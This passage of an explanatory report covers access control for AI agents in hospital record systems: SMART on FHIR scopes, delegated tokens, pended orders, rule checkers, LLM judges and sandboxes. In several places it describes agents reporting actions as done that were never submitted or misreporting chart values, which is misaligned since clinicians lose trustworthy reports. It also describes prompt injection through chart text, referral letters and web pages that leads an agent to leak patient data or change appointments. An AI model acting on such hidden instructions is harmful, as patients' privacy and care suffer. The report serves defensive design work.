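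If the agent has its own identity, the hospital can give it a narrow role, such as reading charts and saving drafts. A physician then delegates one patient's discharge summary to it. This arrangement is the best of the three for accountability but the hardest to build, because a record system designed for human users may have nowhere to record both the physician and the agent for one action.

Epic offers something close to it for phone, desktop and browser applications. After a user signs in, the installed copy of the application creates its own cryptographic keys, and the server gives that copy its own identifier. The copy can then obtain tokens only for that user, and only for the period the user approved. This doesn't by itself give the copy fewer rights than other copies of the same application.

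### SMART on FHIR, step by step

SMART on FHIR is a standard way for an application to get limited access to a record system. It combines FHIR with OAuth 2.0, and hospitals mainly use it to let applications borrow a user's authority. In Epic's version, an assistant that a clinician opens from a patient's chart gets access as follows:

1. The developer registers the application and lists the FHIR interfaces it will call. Epic assigns it a client ID, and the hospital adds the application to its own systems.
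2. The clinician, who has already signed in to Epic, opens the application from the chart. Epic passes it a launch token, which works once and shows that a session is active.
3. The application sends the launch token to the hospital's authorisation server, the program that decides what access to grant. It also sends its client ID and the scopes it wants.
4. If the server approves the request, it returns a short code, which the application exchanges for an access token.
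5. Along with the access token, the server sends the identifier of the patient whose chart is open, known as the "patient in context". It may also identify the hospital visit and the department.
6. The application attaches the access token to every request for data until the token expires.

An application can also start outside Epic. It then sends the clinician to the hospital's own sign-in page.

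The tokens in this process are "bearer" tokens, meaning any program that holds one can use it, so the software around the model has to keep the token out of the text the model reads. Expiry limits the damage if someone steals a token. The sample tokens for signed-in users in Epic's documentation last 54 minutes.

Some applications also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens after the first one expires. When the hospital downloads the application, it can choose how long the refresh token lasts. Epic supports "rolling" refresh tokens, where each replacement keeps the first token's end date, so access stops on a fixed day. It also supports "indefinite" access, where each replacement has a later end date, so access can continue for as long as the application keeps renewing it. An assistant that clinicians open from a chart should rarely need either, because the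 access token usually lasts longer than the clinician needs the application.

### Reading and writing scopes

One of the sample scopes in Epic's documentation is `patient/Immunization.read`. The part before the slash limits whose data the application can reach, the middle part names a type of record, and the last part names the permitted action. This scope lets the application read the immunisation records of the patient in context.

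The part before the slash can take three values:

- `patient/` covers one patient, normally the patient in context.
- `user/` covers every patient whose records the signed-in user may access.
- `system/` is for software that runs with no user signed in.

Epic's samples also include a shorter form, `Patient.read`. Here "Patient" means the type of record that holds a person's name, date of birth and similar details. The scope does not limit the application to one patient, although its name might suggest that.

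Version 2 of the SMART standard replaced the words for actions with letters:

| Letter | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `c` | Create | Save a new document |
| `r` | Read | Fetch one item whose identifier the software already has |
| `u` | Update | Change an existing allergy entry |
| `d` | Delete | Remove an appointment |
| `s` | Search | Find all potassium results since Monday |

An application with `patient/Observation.rs` can read and search one patient's observations, which include laboratory results and vital signs. In the older form, `.read` covered both reading and searching, while `.write` covered creating, updating and deleting. An assistant that only needed to save new drafts would also have received permission to delete documents. With separate letters, a hospital can let the assistant create documents without letting it delete them.

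The permissions for the discharge summary in the previous section translate roughly into the following scopes. The exact list would vary because hospitals' systems support different types of record.

| What the assistant needs | Scope |
|---|---|
| Name, date of birth and record number | `patient/Patient.r` |
| Notes, operation reports, earlier summaries and discharge instructions | `patient/DocumentReference.rs`, `patient/Binary.r` |
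| Procedures | `patient/Procedure.rs` |
| Laboratory results | `patient/Observation.rs` |
| Imaging reports | `patient/DiagnosticReport.rs` |
| Tests still awaiting results | `patient/ServiceRequest.rs` |
| Medication lists | `patient/MedicationRequest.rs`, `patient/MedicationAdministration.rs` |
| Allergies | `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` |
| Long-term diagnoses | `patient/Condition.rs` |
| Booked appointments | `patient/Appointment.rs` |
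| Saving the draft | `patient/DocumentReference.c` |

Notes need two scopes because FHIR stores a document's text separately from its description, such as its title and date. No scope in the list contains `u` or `d`.

Scopes are still too coarse for some purposes. `patient/DocumentReference.rs` covers psychiatric notes as well as wound notes, unless the hospital adds a filter or the clinician's own rights exclude one of them. `patient/DocumentReference.c` lets the assistant create a document but doesn't require it to be an unsigned draft, so the record system has to enforce that separately.

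A hospital also shouldn't judge an application only by the scopes it requests. In one of Epic's examples, the application requests only `launch`, which gives no access to data by itself, but it receives a token with the scopes `openid Patient.read Patient.search`. (`openid` lets the application learn who signed in.) This suggests that an application's access depends more on the interfaces listed in its registration than on its request. The hospital can check that list before enabling the application and check the scopes on a real token afterwards.

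### The overlap rule

When an application acts for a clinician, its effective permission is the overlap of three sets. Let U be what the user may do, A what the hospital has approved the application to do, and K what the current token allows:

*effective permission = U ∩ A ∩ K*

The record system should refuse any request that is not allowed by the user's permissions, the assistant's permissions, and the restrictions on the patient's record. Suppose a physician who is not on the mental health team opens a patient's chart and starts an assistant approved only to read. The system should refuse if the assistant tries to place an order, even though the physician may place orders. It should also refuse to show the assistant the patient's psychiatric notes, because the hospital has restricted them to the mental health team.

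| Request | User allows? | Application allows? | Token allows? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a laboratory result in the open chart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Read a restricted psychiatric note in the open chart | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Order ibuprofen for the same patient | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read the results of another of the physician's patients | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

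The ibuprofen order fails because the application isn't approved to place it. The token doesn't cover the order either, since an authorisation server shouldn't issue a token for something the application isn't approved to do.

Epic's software can also check what kind of user is making a request. Since the May 2022 version, hospitals have been able to set it to reject requests from kinds of users that an interface doesn't support, such as a patient calling an interface meant for administrative staff. A request that passes this check can still fail if the individual user lacks the necessary rights. If an application signs in with a fixed username and password instead of OAuth, the software cannot check it against a specific user and treats it as a background system.

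The rule gives little protection unless at least one of the three sets is narrow. If a physician can open every chart, the hospital has approved the application for every type of record, and the token uses `user/` scopes, the overlap is nearly everything the physician can do. The token is usually the easiest to narrow because it can change with every chart.

The rule also applies only where the record system itself checks what the user may see. Some assistants fetch data through an account with broad access and then use their own code to hide what the user shouldn't see. A mistake in that code could expose any chart the account can open.

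### Permissions in three hospital assistants

Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare se integra con Epic para analizar historiales médicos* reports that OpenAI announced a connection between ChatGPT and Epic on 1 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the connection is currently read-only. It cannot change records, place orders, message patients or override restrictions on a chart. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account. An administrator chooses which staff roles may use the connection, but these settings cannot give anyone more access than they already have in Epic.

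Clinicians can ask about a patient by record number or full name, which suggests that the token isn't limited to one open chart. If it isn't, ChatGPT could reach any patient whose records the clinician may open. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* says some deployments will have the option of running ChatGPT inside the record system, where the limit may be tighter. OpenAI's help page doesn't list the tokens' scopes or lifetime, or explain whether Epic's log distinguishes ChatGPT's requests from the clinician's own.

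The read-only limit applies to Epic but not to every tool in the same workspace. The connection also works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a clinician has also connected a tool that can send email, an instruction hidden in a chart might cause the model to send patient information out, even though the model cannot change the chart. The risk therefore depends on which other tools the hospital allows.

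The published test results concern the quality of answers, so they don't settle on whose authority the model acts. In OpenAI's own evaluation, physicians rated 99.1% of responses as safe across 4,363 ratings, but Diario TI points out that the announcement included neither the full protocol nor independent clinical validation.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs inside Epic at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, an open model, on the hospital's own server. When a clinician opens it, Epic issues a token that limits access to the selected patient and to what both the clinician's role and the application's permissions allow.

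In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant, and 18 of them used it daily. The hospital then opened it to other physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. This shows that access through the clinician's own rights can be practical in routine work. Griot and colleagues studied adoption and did not report a security test, so their results don't show whether the limits withstand attack.

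The software around the model gathers most of the patient's information before the model produces an answer. It always includes basic details, allergies, conditions, medications and immunisations, and it adds as many as 20 signed documents from the chart. A hidden instruction is therefore less likely to make the model open another patient's chart than if the model chose which records to fetch. But the model may read far more than it needs to answer a simple question.

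Even with correct permissions, an assistant may not receive every record it is allowed to read. One physician reported that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports. Griot and colleagues attribute a missing pathology result to faulty indexing in the hospital's FHIR system.

The assistant also reads up to ten recent documents from a regional health network and searches the hospital's internal procedures. Both sources are outside Epic, so Epic's token cannot control access to them. The internal procedures contain no patient data, but the regional documents do, and the paper doesn't explain whose credential the assistant uses to access that network. The paper also gives no scope strings or token lifetimes and doesn't specify whether the log separates the assistant's actions from the clinician's.

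Griot and colleagues state that the application stores no data after a session ends. But the interface lists earlier conversations, and the researchers later classified users' first messages, so the hospital must have kept some of the text. Epic's restrictions on a chart do not automatically apply to patient details copied into a conversation.

Keio University Hospital in Tokyo connected GPT-4.1 to a data warehouse instead of its live record system. The hospital copies patient data from the record system to the warehouse every 24 hours. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes tools built with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Each tool inserts values that the model supplies, such as a patient's number and a range of dates, into a database query that the researchers wrote in advance.

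The model could request laboratory results but could not write its own query to delete a table. The laboratory tool returned no more than 1,000 records at a time and rejected a request that matched 2,513. Masayoshi and colleagues tested the system on eight past patients, running each task ten times. It almost always completed simple tasks correctly, and its errors came mainly from unsuitable date ranges and misread results.

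The model supplied the patient's number to the tools, so their design did not tie the model to one patient. The preprint says that access restrictions stopped the tools from retrieving patients' sex and age, but it doesn't identify the database account or explain whether a clinician's own rights would apply. If the tools used one account for everybody, a user might be able to obtain the results of any patient in the warehouse. A hospital that gave the tools to its staff would have to solve this problem, although a small retrospective study didn't need to.

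In one case in the Keio tests, the model had no antibiotic data and reported two drugs that appeared only as an example in its instructions. Permissions that are too narrow could also lead a model to invent answers, because it would lack the data it needs.

### Jobs that run with no clinician present

Some jobs, such as preparing summaries overnight, run without a signed-in user, so the model cannot act on a user's authority. Epic's list of outside products includes "fully autonomous" billing software, which reads clinical documentation, assigns billing codes and sends charges back to the record system with no user involved. A human coder handles the cases it cannot complete.

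For such a job, the application proves its identity with a private key and receives an access token, which lasts an hour in Epic's example. It can get a token only after the hospital's administrator has linked it to an Epic user account. Epic's software then checks that account's rights and records the application's requests under that account. The overlap rule still applies, with the background account in place of the clinician.

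The administrator's choice of account therefore matters a great deal. A new account that can only read charts on one ward limits a faulty job to that ward. If the administrator instead links the application to an existing account with wide rights, much of that protection disappears. A `system/` scope cannot make up for a poor choice, because on its own it restricts which types of record the application can access, but not which patients' records.

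A hospital could instead let a clinician authorise the overnight job with a refresh token. This keeps the job within that clinician's access rights, but the log would show a physician opening 30 charts at three in the morning. The job might also stop when the physician left the hospital, or continue in their name if nobody cancelled the token. A service account with a narrow role would make the log more accurate about who did the work.

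Epic recommends that developers register the clinician-facing and background parts of a product separately, each with only the interfaces it needs. This would keep the assistant that staff use during the day from getting the overnight job's access rights. Separate registration doesn't control who reads the output, so a summary that draws on psychiatric notes may still reveal their contents to a nurse who could not open them. The hospital can leave restricted records out of shared summaries, or have the software check each reader's rights to every source before displaying a summary.

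### Agents that operate the screen

An agent that operates the record system by clicking and typing inherits the clinician's whole session and has no scopes of its own. The overlap rule therefore does not limit the agent further, and its effective permission in the record system is U, the clinician's full permissions.

A hospital can restore some limits by giving the agent a separate desktop and its own user account with a narrow role, but the account must still be able to open the chart of any patient a clinician might ask about, so it has the same weakness as a service account. The log shows the agent's name, so the software also has to record which clinician started each task. Where a suitable FHIR interface exists, a token for one patient gives much tighter control. Screen access is easier to justify for older systems without one.

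### Agents that pass work to other agents

Suppose a discharge assistant asks a scheduling agent to book a follow-up appointment. If the assistant passes on its own token, the scheduling agent can also read the patient's notes, which it doesn't need for a booking. If the scheduling agent uses its own service account, the assistant may get it to change any clinic's diary. An instruction in a referral letter could then affect appointments through an agent that never read the letter, much as a text message could remove an app in Ji and colleagues' phone example.

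A safer method is for the authorisation server to issue a new, narrower token for each piece of work. OAuth has an extension for this called Token Exchange. A program presents the token it holds and requests another with fewer scopes, and the new token can identify both the user and the program acting for them. For the booking, it might cover one patient's appointments and nothing else. If P₁ is the first agent's effective permission, A₂ the second agent's approval and K₂ what the new token allows, the second agent's permission is:

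*P₂ = P₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ K₂*

Permissions can then only stay the same or shrink as work passes from one agent to the next. The method fails if any agent in the chain can switch to a more powerful account of its own. It also requires every system involved to accept such tokens. The sources on the three hospital assistants don't describe any handover of this kind.

### What the standards leave open

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out many of these problems in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and NIST invited comments until 2 April. The paper contains questions and suggested standards but no requirements for hospitals.

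Several of the standards it lists could support parts of the arrangements above. OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth, identifies the person who signed in. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity, so an agent can prove which program it is without a shared password. SCIM lets an organisation create, update and remove accounts across many systems, which could help a hospital close a retired agent's accounts. Next Generation Access Control can base access decisions on attributes of the user and the data, and it supports delegation.

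The list also includes MCP, the standard that Keio's tools use. Booth and colleagues explain that MCP relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect to delegate rights and check identities. A hospital therefore can't tell whose rights a product has from a vendor's claim that it uses MCP. The hospital has to ask which credential each tool presents and whether that credential changes with the user.

The paper leaves the hardest questions open. It asks how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" a person. It also asks how to tie the agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions, and whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources. Hospitals already face this last question when they prepare summaries overnight.

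Booth and colleagues plan to produce a practical guide with example systems built from commercial products. They suggest uses in office work, security and software development, but give no clinical example. The project excludes outside agents from untrusted sources and systems that only retrieve documents for a model to use in its answer. Much of the Brussels assistant works by this kind of retrieval, so the guide might not cover it, even though the assistant reads patients' charts every day.

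## Separating the rights to read, draft and write

Scopes alone cannot restrict the discharge assistant to writing unsigned drafts. The same gap is more dangerous for a medication order, because a nurse may give the drug within minutes. A hospital therefore needs software that separates preparing an action from carrying it out.

### Four levels of action

| Level | What the model's software may do | Example | What must happen before care changes |
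|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch information from the chart and display it | Report the latest potassium result | Somebody relies on the answer |
| Draft outside the chart | Produce text that is not yet part of the chart | Suggest a reply to a patient's message | A clinician sends the text or copies it into the chart |
| Pend | Save an unsigned note or a pended order | Fill in an order for potassium | An authorised clinician signs |
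| Write with effect | Change something that other people or systems act on | Activate the order, message the patient, book a visit | Nothing more |

The connection between ChatGPT and Epic is at the first level because it can only read. Tools that draft replies to patients are at the second level. Washington University in St. Louis uses an Epic tool that reads a patient's message and relevant parts of the chart, then suggests an answer. A member of the care team edits, approves or discards each draft, and the tool never sends one itself.

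Epic's assistant for clinicians, Art, also works at the third level. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* reports that orders and notes from a visit go into a "shopping cart", which the clinician reviews and signs at the end. Another Epic tool appears to reach the fourth level. Epic's chief medical officer told TechTarget (*Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*) that it can read a chest X-ray report, add an unexpected finding to the patient's record and schedule the follow-up appointment. She did not say whether anyone approves these steps first.

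### What software must enforce at each boundary

An assistant that only reads or drafts outside the chart should have no credentials that allow it to write to the record system. The software also has to deliver the model's text only to the person who asked for it.

An assistant that prepares orders for a clinician to sign needs some right to write, so the record system has to restrict what it writes. The system should accept new unsigned items, mark them as prepared by a model, and refuse changes to signed ones. The pharmacy's systems should not act on an item until a clinician signs it. An order sent through FHIR has a status field that can mark it as a draft or as active, and a scope that permits creating orders may allow both. Software outside the model should therefore set the status to draft, and the record system should reject any other value from the assistant's application.

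Signing should require a right that the agent's credential lacks, and the signature should apply only to the exact order the clinician saw. Suppose a physician reviews a dose of 30 milliequivalents, and the agent changes it to 60 just before the physician clicks "Sign". The record system should detect the change and prompt the physician to review the order again.

An agent that operates the screen can click "Sign" in the clinician's session, which makes the boundary between drafting and writing hard to enforce. The hospital could require a password or a badge tap for each signature and keep both out of the agent's reach. If the agent has its own account, the hospital can withhold the right to sign from that account.

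### One medication order, from request to signature

Suppose a patient's potassium is 3.2, and the physician asks an assistant to prepare a replacement dose using the potassium rule from MedAgentBench.

1. The model outputs requests for the patient's latest potassium result, kidney function, current drugs and allergies. The software fetches them with a token that covers only this patient.
2. The model calculates a dose of 30 milliequivalents and outputs a request to prepare an order, with the drug, dose, route and reason.
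3. The software takes the patient's identity from the open chart, not from the model's text, and checks the order against the hospital's rules.
4. The record system saves the order as pended.
5. The physician sees the order beside the potassium result, the time of the test and the kidney function, and then signs, corrects or discards it.
6. The pharmacy receives the order only if the physician has signed it.

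The model has done the search and the arithmetic and filled in the form without any right to sign the order. If a hidden instruction in the chart led it to request 300 milliequivalents, a dose limit would block the order. The software would also have no signing operation to run if the model requested one.

A request for 40 milliequivalents might pass the dose limit even though the correct dose is 30. A rule that recalculated the dose from the stored result would catch this error, but many drugs have no simple dosing formula, and for those the physician would be the only remaining check.

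Holding orders as pending also creates a new risk that a patient will miss care because nobody signed the order. The record system should display unsigned orders prominently and cancel old ones, since a dose based on Monday's potassium result may be wrong by Wednesday.

### Why read-only access still carries risk

A model with read-only access to charts can still reveal their contents. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* cites an experiment in which malicious instructions on web pages made an agent reveal users' earlier conversations with it. A hospital assistant that remembers conversations may hold details from many charts, so the article recommends a separate memory for each signed-in user of a patient chatbot. Clinicians' assistants also need a separate memory for each user, and perhaps for each patient.

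A summary can also mislead the clinician who reads it. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, a 2026 workshop paper by Zheng, Chua and colleagues, cites a study of medical summaries in which clinically relevant omissions (3.45%) were more common than invented statements (1.47%). Omissions are also harder to catch, as in the example of the missing lithium.

Linking each statement in a summary to its source in the chart helps with invented facts but does little for missing ones. For the most important facts, such as allergies and blood thinners, the software can copy the entries directly from the record and display them beside the summary, so the model cannot leave them out.

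### Checks between a proposed and an executed action

A model's request can go through three kinds of check before it takes effect. Software first compares the request with a fixed list of permitted operations, then applies clinical rules. Finally, a person approves or rejects the action. This order saves clinicians' time because they never see requests that software can refuse with certainty.

The operations on the list should be narrow. "Pend a medication order for the open chart" is a useful entry, whereas "update the record" would permit almost anything. The clinical rules then examine the contents of a permitted request:

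- **Patient identity:** the order and the results behind it belong to the patient whose chart is open.
- **Dose:** the amount and unit fall within the limits for this drug and this patient.
- **Required results:** the agent has retrieved the laboratory result that the order depends on, and the result is recent enough.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (October 2026) proposes a similar workflow with four stages. The system first verifies the user's identity and limits how many requests they can make. It then screens the input for known attack patterns. When the model requests a tool, a third stage checks that the action is within the model's permitted scope. A clinician or system administrator must then approve any high-impact action, such as changing a record or starting a referral.

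The article presents this workflow as a concept that still needs validation in real health systems, and reports no test of it. The second stage looks weakest, since a similar filter in Kearns's experiment missed most of the attacks made through chart fields. The third stage determines whether the model may prepare a potassium order, but not whether the dose is right, so a hospital would have to add clinical rules.

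Zheng and colleagues propose a design centred on such rules. Its runtime, a layer of software beneath the agent, turns each request into a plan and checks the steps against the rules. Their example is a patient with metastatic colorectal cancer whose tumour has a KRAS mutation, which makes the drug cetuximab unsuitable. The runtime fetches the genetic result and the patient's medication list, and a model drafts possible treatments. If cetuximab is among them, a rule detects the forbidden combination, and the runtime logs a warning instead of recommending the drug.

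The runtime would treat firm contraindications differently from guidelines that clinicians sometimes have good reason to set aside. A clinician could override such a guideline by recording a reason and signing for it. The runtime would also examine the agent's whole plan, because an agent may combine several permitted queries to obtain information that hospital policy forbids.

Zheng and colleagues call their work a vision paper and don't claim to have built the system. They write that its safety would hold "by construction", but this would be true only of dangers covered by a correct rule. They accept that guidelines contain ambiguities and exceptions, and would turn only the clearest parts into rules. A hospital could then run each set of rules on past patients and count how often it wrongly refused or permitted an action.

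Neither design has been tested as a whole, but researchers have tested some of the parts. Kearns's redesign included a fixed tool list, and Ji and colleagues' system enforced rules about where information came from. Both reduced successful attacks. A more recent experiment tested clinical rules against ordinary mistakes.

### An experiment with planted errors

Some developers use a second language model, called a judge, to review an agent's work. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested how well such judges recognise dangerous mistakes. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 faulty copies, planting one error in each, drawn from eight types. Six openly available models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately.

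A judge that flagged everything would catch every error, so Ghafouri scored the judges on pairs, each consisting of a faulty run and its correct original:

*score = (pairs where only the faulty run was flagged − pairs where only the correct run was flagged) ÷ all pairs*

A perfect judge scores 1, and one that can't tell correct runs from incorrect ones scores about 0. Judges that saw only the task and the agent's final answer scored about 0, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. They couldn't detect an error that left the answer unchanged. For instance, an agent that skips a required laboratory test may still report that it placed the order.

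Judges improved when they could see the agent's tool calls, and improved by a further 0.39 when they also saw the record system's responses. With the full history of each run, they scored 0.75 and flagged only about 6% of correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve the judges overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value from the chart.

Ghafouri also tested a rule-based checker, an ordinary program that verifies details such as patient identity, doses and required laboratory results. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that the checker caught and the percentage that a majority of the six judges caught when they had the full history.

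| Planted error | Faulty runs | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order decision contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 90% |
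| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. The judges caught every wrong code, all of which the checker missed. The dozen or so errors that both missed must all have been misreported values, since the checker or the judges caught every error of the other seven types. In some of these cases, a judge wrote that the value contradicted the record but still rated the run as safe.

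MedAgentBench's grader accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check. The grader also depends on reference answers, so a hospital could not use it on live patients. The checker and the judges didn't need those answers, but the checker needed access to the full record.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well these checks would work in a hospital. Each run had only one artificial error, while real mistakes may be subtler or come in groups. The study used one simulated record system with short tasks. Of the 34 correct runs with medication orders, 32 came from scripts instead of a working agent. Predefined rules assigned the severity of each error, and no clinician reviewed them.

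The study also can't show how often the checker would block a correct order. Ghafouri counted a run as correct only if it had passed the checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on those runs. A hospital would need to measure its false alarm rate before letting it block orders.

False alarms would also matter, because real errors should be rarer than planted ones and a larger share of the judges' warnings would therefore be false. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. In 1,000 runs, that judge would produce about 34 warnings, about 25 of them false. A tired clinician could soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

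### Whether clinicians catch what remains

Human approval is the last check in both designs, and hospitals often describe it as the reason their use of models is safe. How much safety it provides depends on how closely clinicians look at what they approve. Zheng and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 points when a language model gave them plausible but wrong suggestions, even though they had formal training in the use of AI. Zheng and colleagues also cite research that found clinicians override about 90% of drug interaction alerts that aren't tailored to the patient.

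An override isn't always a mistake, because many generic alerts are irrelevant to the patient. But an alert that clinicians dismiss nine times in ten is a poor template for an approval step. The two figures come from diagnosis and drug alerts, so they don't measure how often physicians miss errors in orders that a language model has prepared.

Acceptance rates can't supply that number either. Epic reports that staff at Summit Health, a medical group in New Jersey, accepted without edits 92% of the model's responses to questions about prior authorisation (an insurer's approval before treatment), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). The rate could be that high because the drafts were very good or because staff approved them without reading closely.

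A rough formula shows how much depends on the reviewer:

*errors that take effect = orders proposed × share wrong × share the rules miss × share the clinician misses*

Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 orders and 2% of them are wrong. If rules catch 71% of the errors, as Ghafouri's checker did, about six remain. If the clinician approving the orders misses half of those, three get through. If the clinician misses 90%, more than five get through, so the approval step adds very little. These figures are illustrative and assume that the errors the rules miss are as easy for clinicians to spot as any others.

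In the same example, only about one order in 170 is still wrong after the rule checks, so a physician might sign correct orders for days before seeing an error. Improving those checks makes attention even harder to sustain, because people have less reason to look closely when the drafts are almost always right.

Hospitals can ask clinicians for fewer decisions and make each one easier to judge. Software can refuse forbidden actions without asking a clinician, and it can let an agent fetch another laboratory result from the open chart without approval. Some low-risk actions that go beyond reading might not need individual approval either. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, Epic's director of AI describes an agent that finds that a patient is behind on vaccinations and sends a notification. A hospital could approve the wording of such a message once and limit the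 agent to that template.

Every medication order would still need a signature, but some need more attention than others. A physician could sign routine orders together at the end of a visit. An order for insulin, or for a dose that differs greatly from the patient's previous one, would appear on its own with the relevant results beside it.

Some evidence supports this approach. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in intensive care units, where alerts tailored to the patients reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations. Ghafouri's results also suggest that reviewers should see the record system's responses, not just the agent's answer or reasoning. But the trial studied alerts and Ghafouri studied model judges, so neither shows how well a physician would review a pended order.

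A hospital can test how well its clinicians catch errors by planting known ones in practice charts, on a test copy of the record system, and counting how many they find. It could vary the number of orders and the way the evidence is shown. If clinicians miss many of the errors, the hospital should narrow what the agent may propose instead of relying on the clinician's signature.

### What agents at Advocate Health and ECU Health may do

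Epic's Agent Factory lets hospitals build agents without writing code. Only early adopters use it so far, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. The early adopters include Advocate Health and ECU Health, a nine-hospital system in North Carolina.

In March 2026, HIStalk's *Monday Morning Update 3/30/26* (2026) reported that Advocate had four prototypes for verifying complex pharmacy orders and preparing infusion charts, and planned to start using them in July. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes the resulting agents. One reads a patient's history, medications and notes and writes a summary for the pharmacist who verifies the orders. Others automate parts of infusion scheduling and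 send or prepare messages to patients through MyChart, Epic's patient portal.

ECU Health's two agents write summaries, one for nurses who handle transfers between hospitals and one for case managers who plan discharges. Based on these descriptions, both seem to read and draft without changing orders.

| Agent | Reported work | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate, pharmacy | Summarises the chart for order verification | Read and draft |
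| Advocate, infusion | Automates parts of scheduling and patient messages | Pend or write with effect; approval not disclosed |
| ECU, transfers | Summarises the chart for transfer nurses | Read and draft |
| ECU, discharge planning | Summarises the stay for case managers | Read and draft |

The infusion agents are the hardest to classify. If they book appointments and send messages without approval, they are writing, but if staff confirm each step, they are only drafting. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) calls Advocate's agents "autonomous" without specifying their permissions. *Epic Is Letting Health Systems Build Their Own Agents* quotes an Epic vice president telling MedCity News that Agent Factory works within "existing guardrails and controls", but gives no further detail.

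A hospital shouldn't treat an agent's summaries as harmless, even when the agent has no right to change anything. For example, pharmacists verify physicians' orders as a safety check. If the pharmacy agent's summary omits a drug interaction and the pharmacist relies on it, the summary weakens that check.

ECU Health reports that its transfer agent has produced no hallucinations since it went into use, but HLTH doesn't explain how staff looked for them or whether they also counted omissions. ECU shortened the discharge agent's summaries soon after launch because users found them too long. Users were much happier with the new version, but it leaves out more of the chart, and their satisfaction doesn't show whether the missing facts mattered. It's also unclear which agent produced the reported saving of about 20 hours a week, since HLTH attributes it to the transfer agent and Epic to the discharge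 summaries.

Other hospitals have been more cautious about clinical agents. A Mass General Brigham executive told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Health systems scale AI agents*, that the health system had not broadly deployed autonomous agents because strong governance, security and monitoring had to come first.

The range of actions that agents can take is also growing. In October 2026 Epic launched Connectors, which let its agents, including those that hospitals build in Agent Factory, get information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). As with the other tools in a ChatGPT workspace, this could let an agent that can only read the chart make changes in another application. A hospital therefore has to set an access level for each connected application and review an agent's permissions again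 whenever someone adds a connection.

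## Isolating the model's machine, credentials and network

Checks on a proposed order cover only requests made through the record system's tools. But the software around a model runs on a computer that may hold files and passwords and have network connections to much of the hospital. If an agent can run code or commands, an instruction hidden in a letter could lead it to use any of these without proposing an order.

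Asking a person to approve each command gives limited protection. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic later ran the agent's commands in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what they can reach, which cut prompts by 84%. Engineers can set limits like these on an agent's machine, credentials and network, and the limits don't depend on the text the model produces.

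### A sandbox for the agent's process

A sandbox restricts what a running program can see and do on its computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits for each part of an agent, including a restricted view of the files and no credentials unless someone grants them. The discharge assistant's sandbox might contain only the assistant's software and a temporary folder for the current patient. A command to open another patient's folder would fail because that folder isn't in the sandbox.

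The strength of a sandbox depends largely on how it isolates programs from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles their requests to open files and connections. The table's ratings come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for engineers.

| Technology | What separates the agent from the host computer | Strength | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules on files and connections; same kernel as the host | Good | Very low |
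| Container | Its own view of files, programs and network; same kernel | Depends on the setup | Low |
| gVisor | A program that intercepts requests before they reach the host's kernel | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A simulated computer with its own kernel | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

A flaw in a shared kernel could let a program escape from a container to the host. gVisor and virtual machines make this harder, though they can slow the program down, depending on what it does. gVisor barely slows pure calculation, but it can make a program that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower.

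A virtual machine also makes some uses of root much safer. An agent with root inside a disposable virtual machine could wreck that machine but would have no rights over the physical server. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained root inside the virtual machine.

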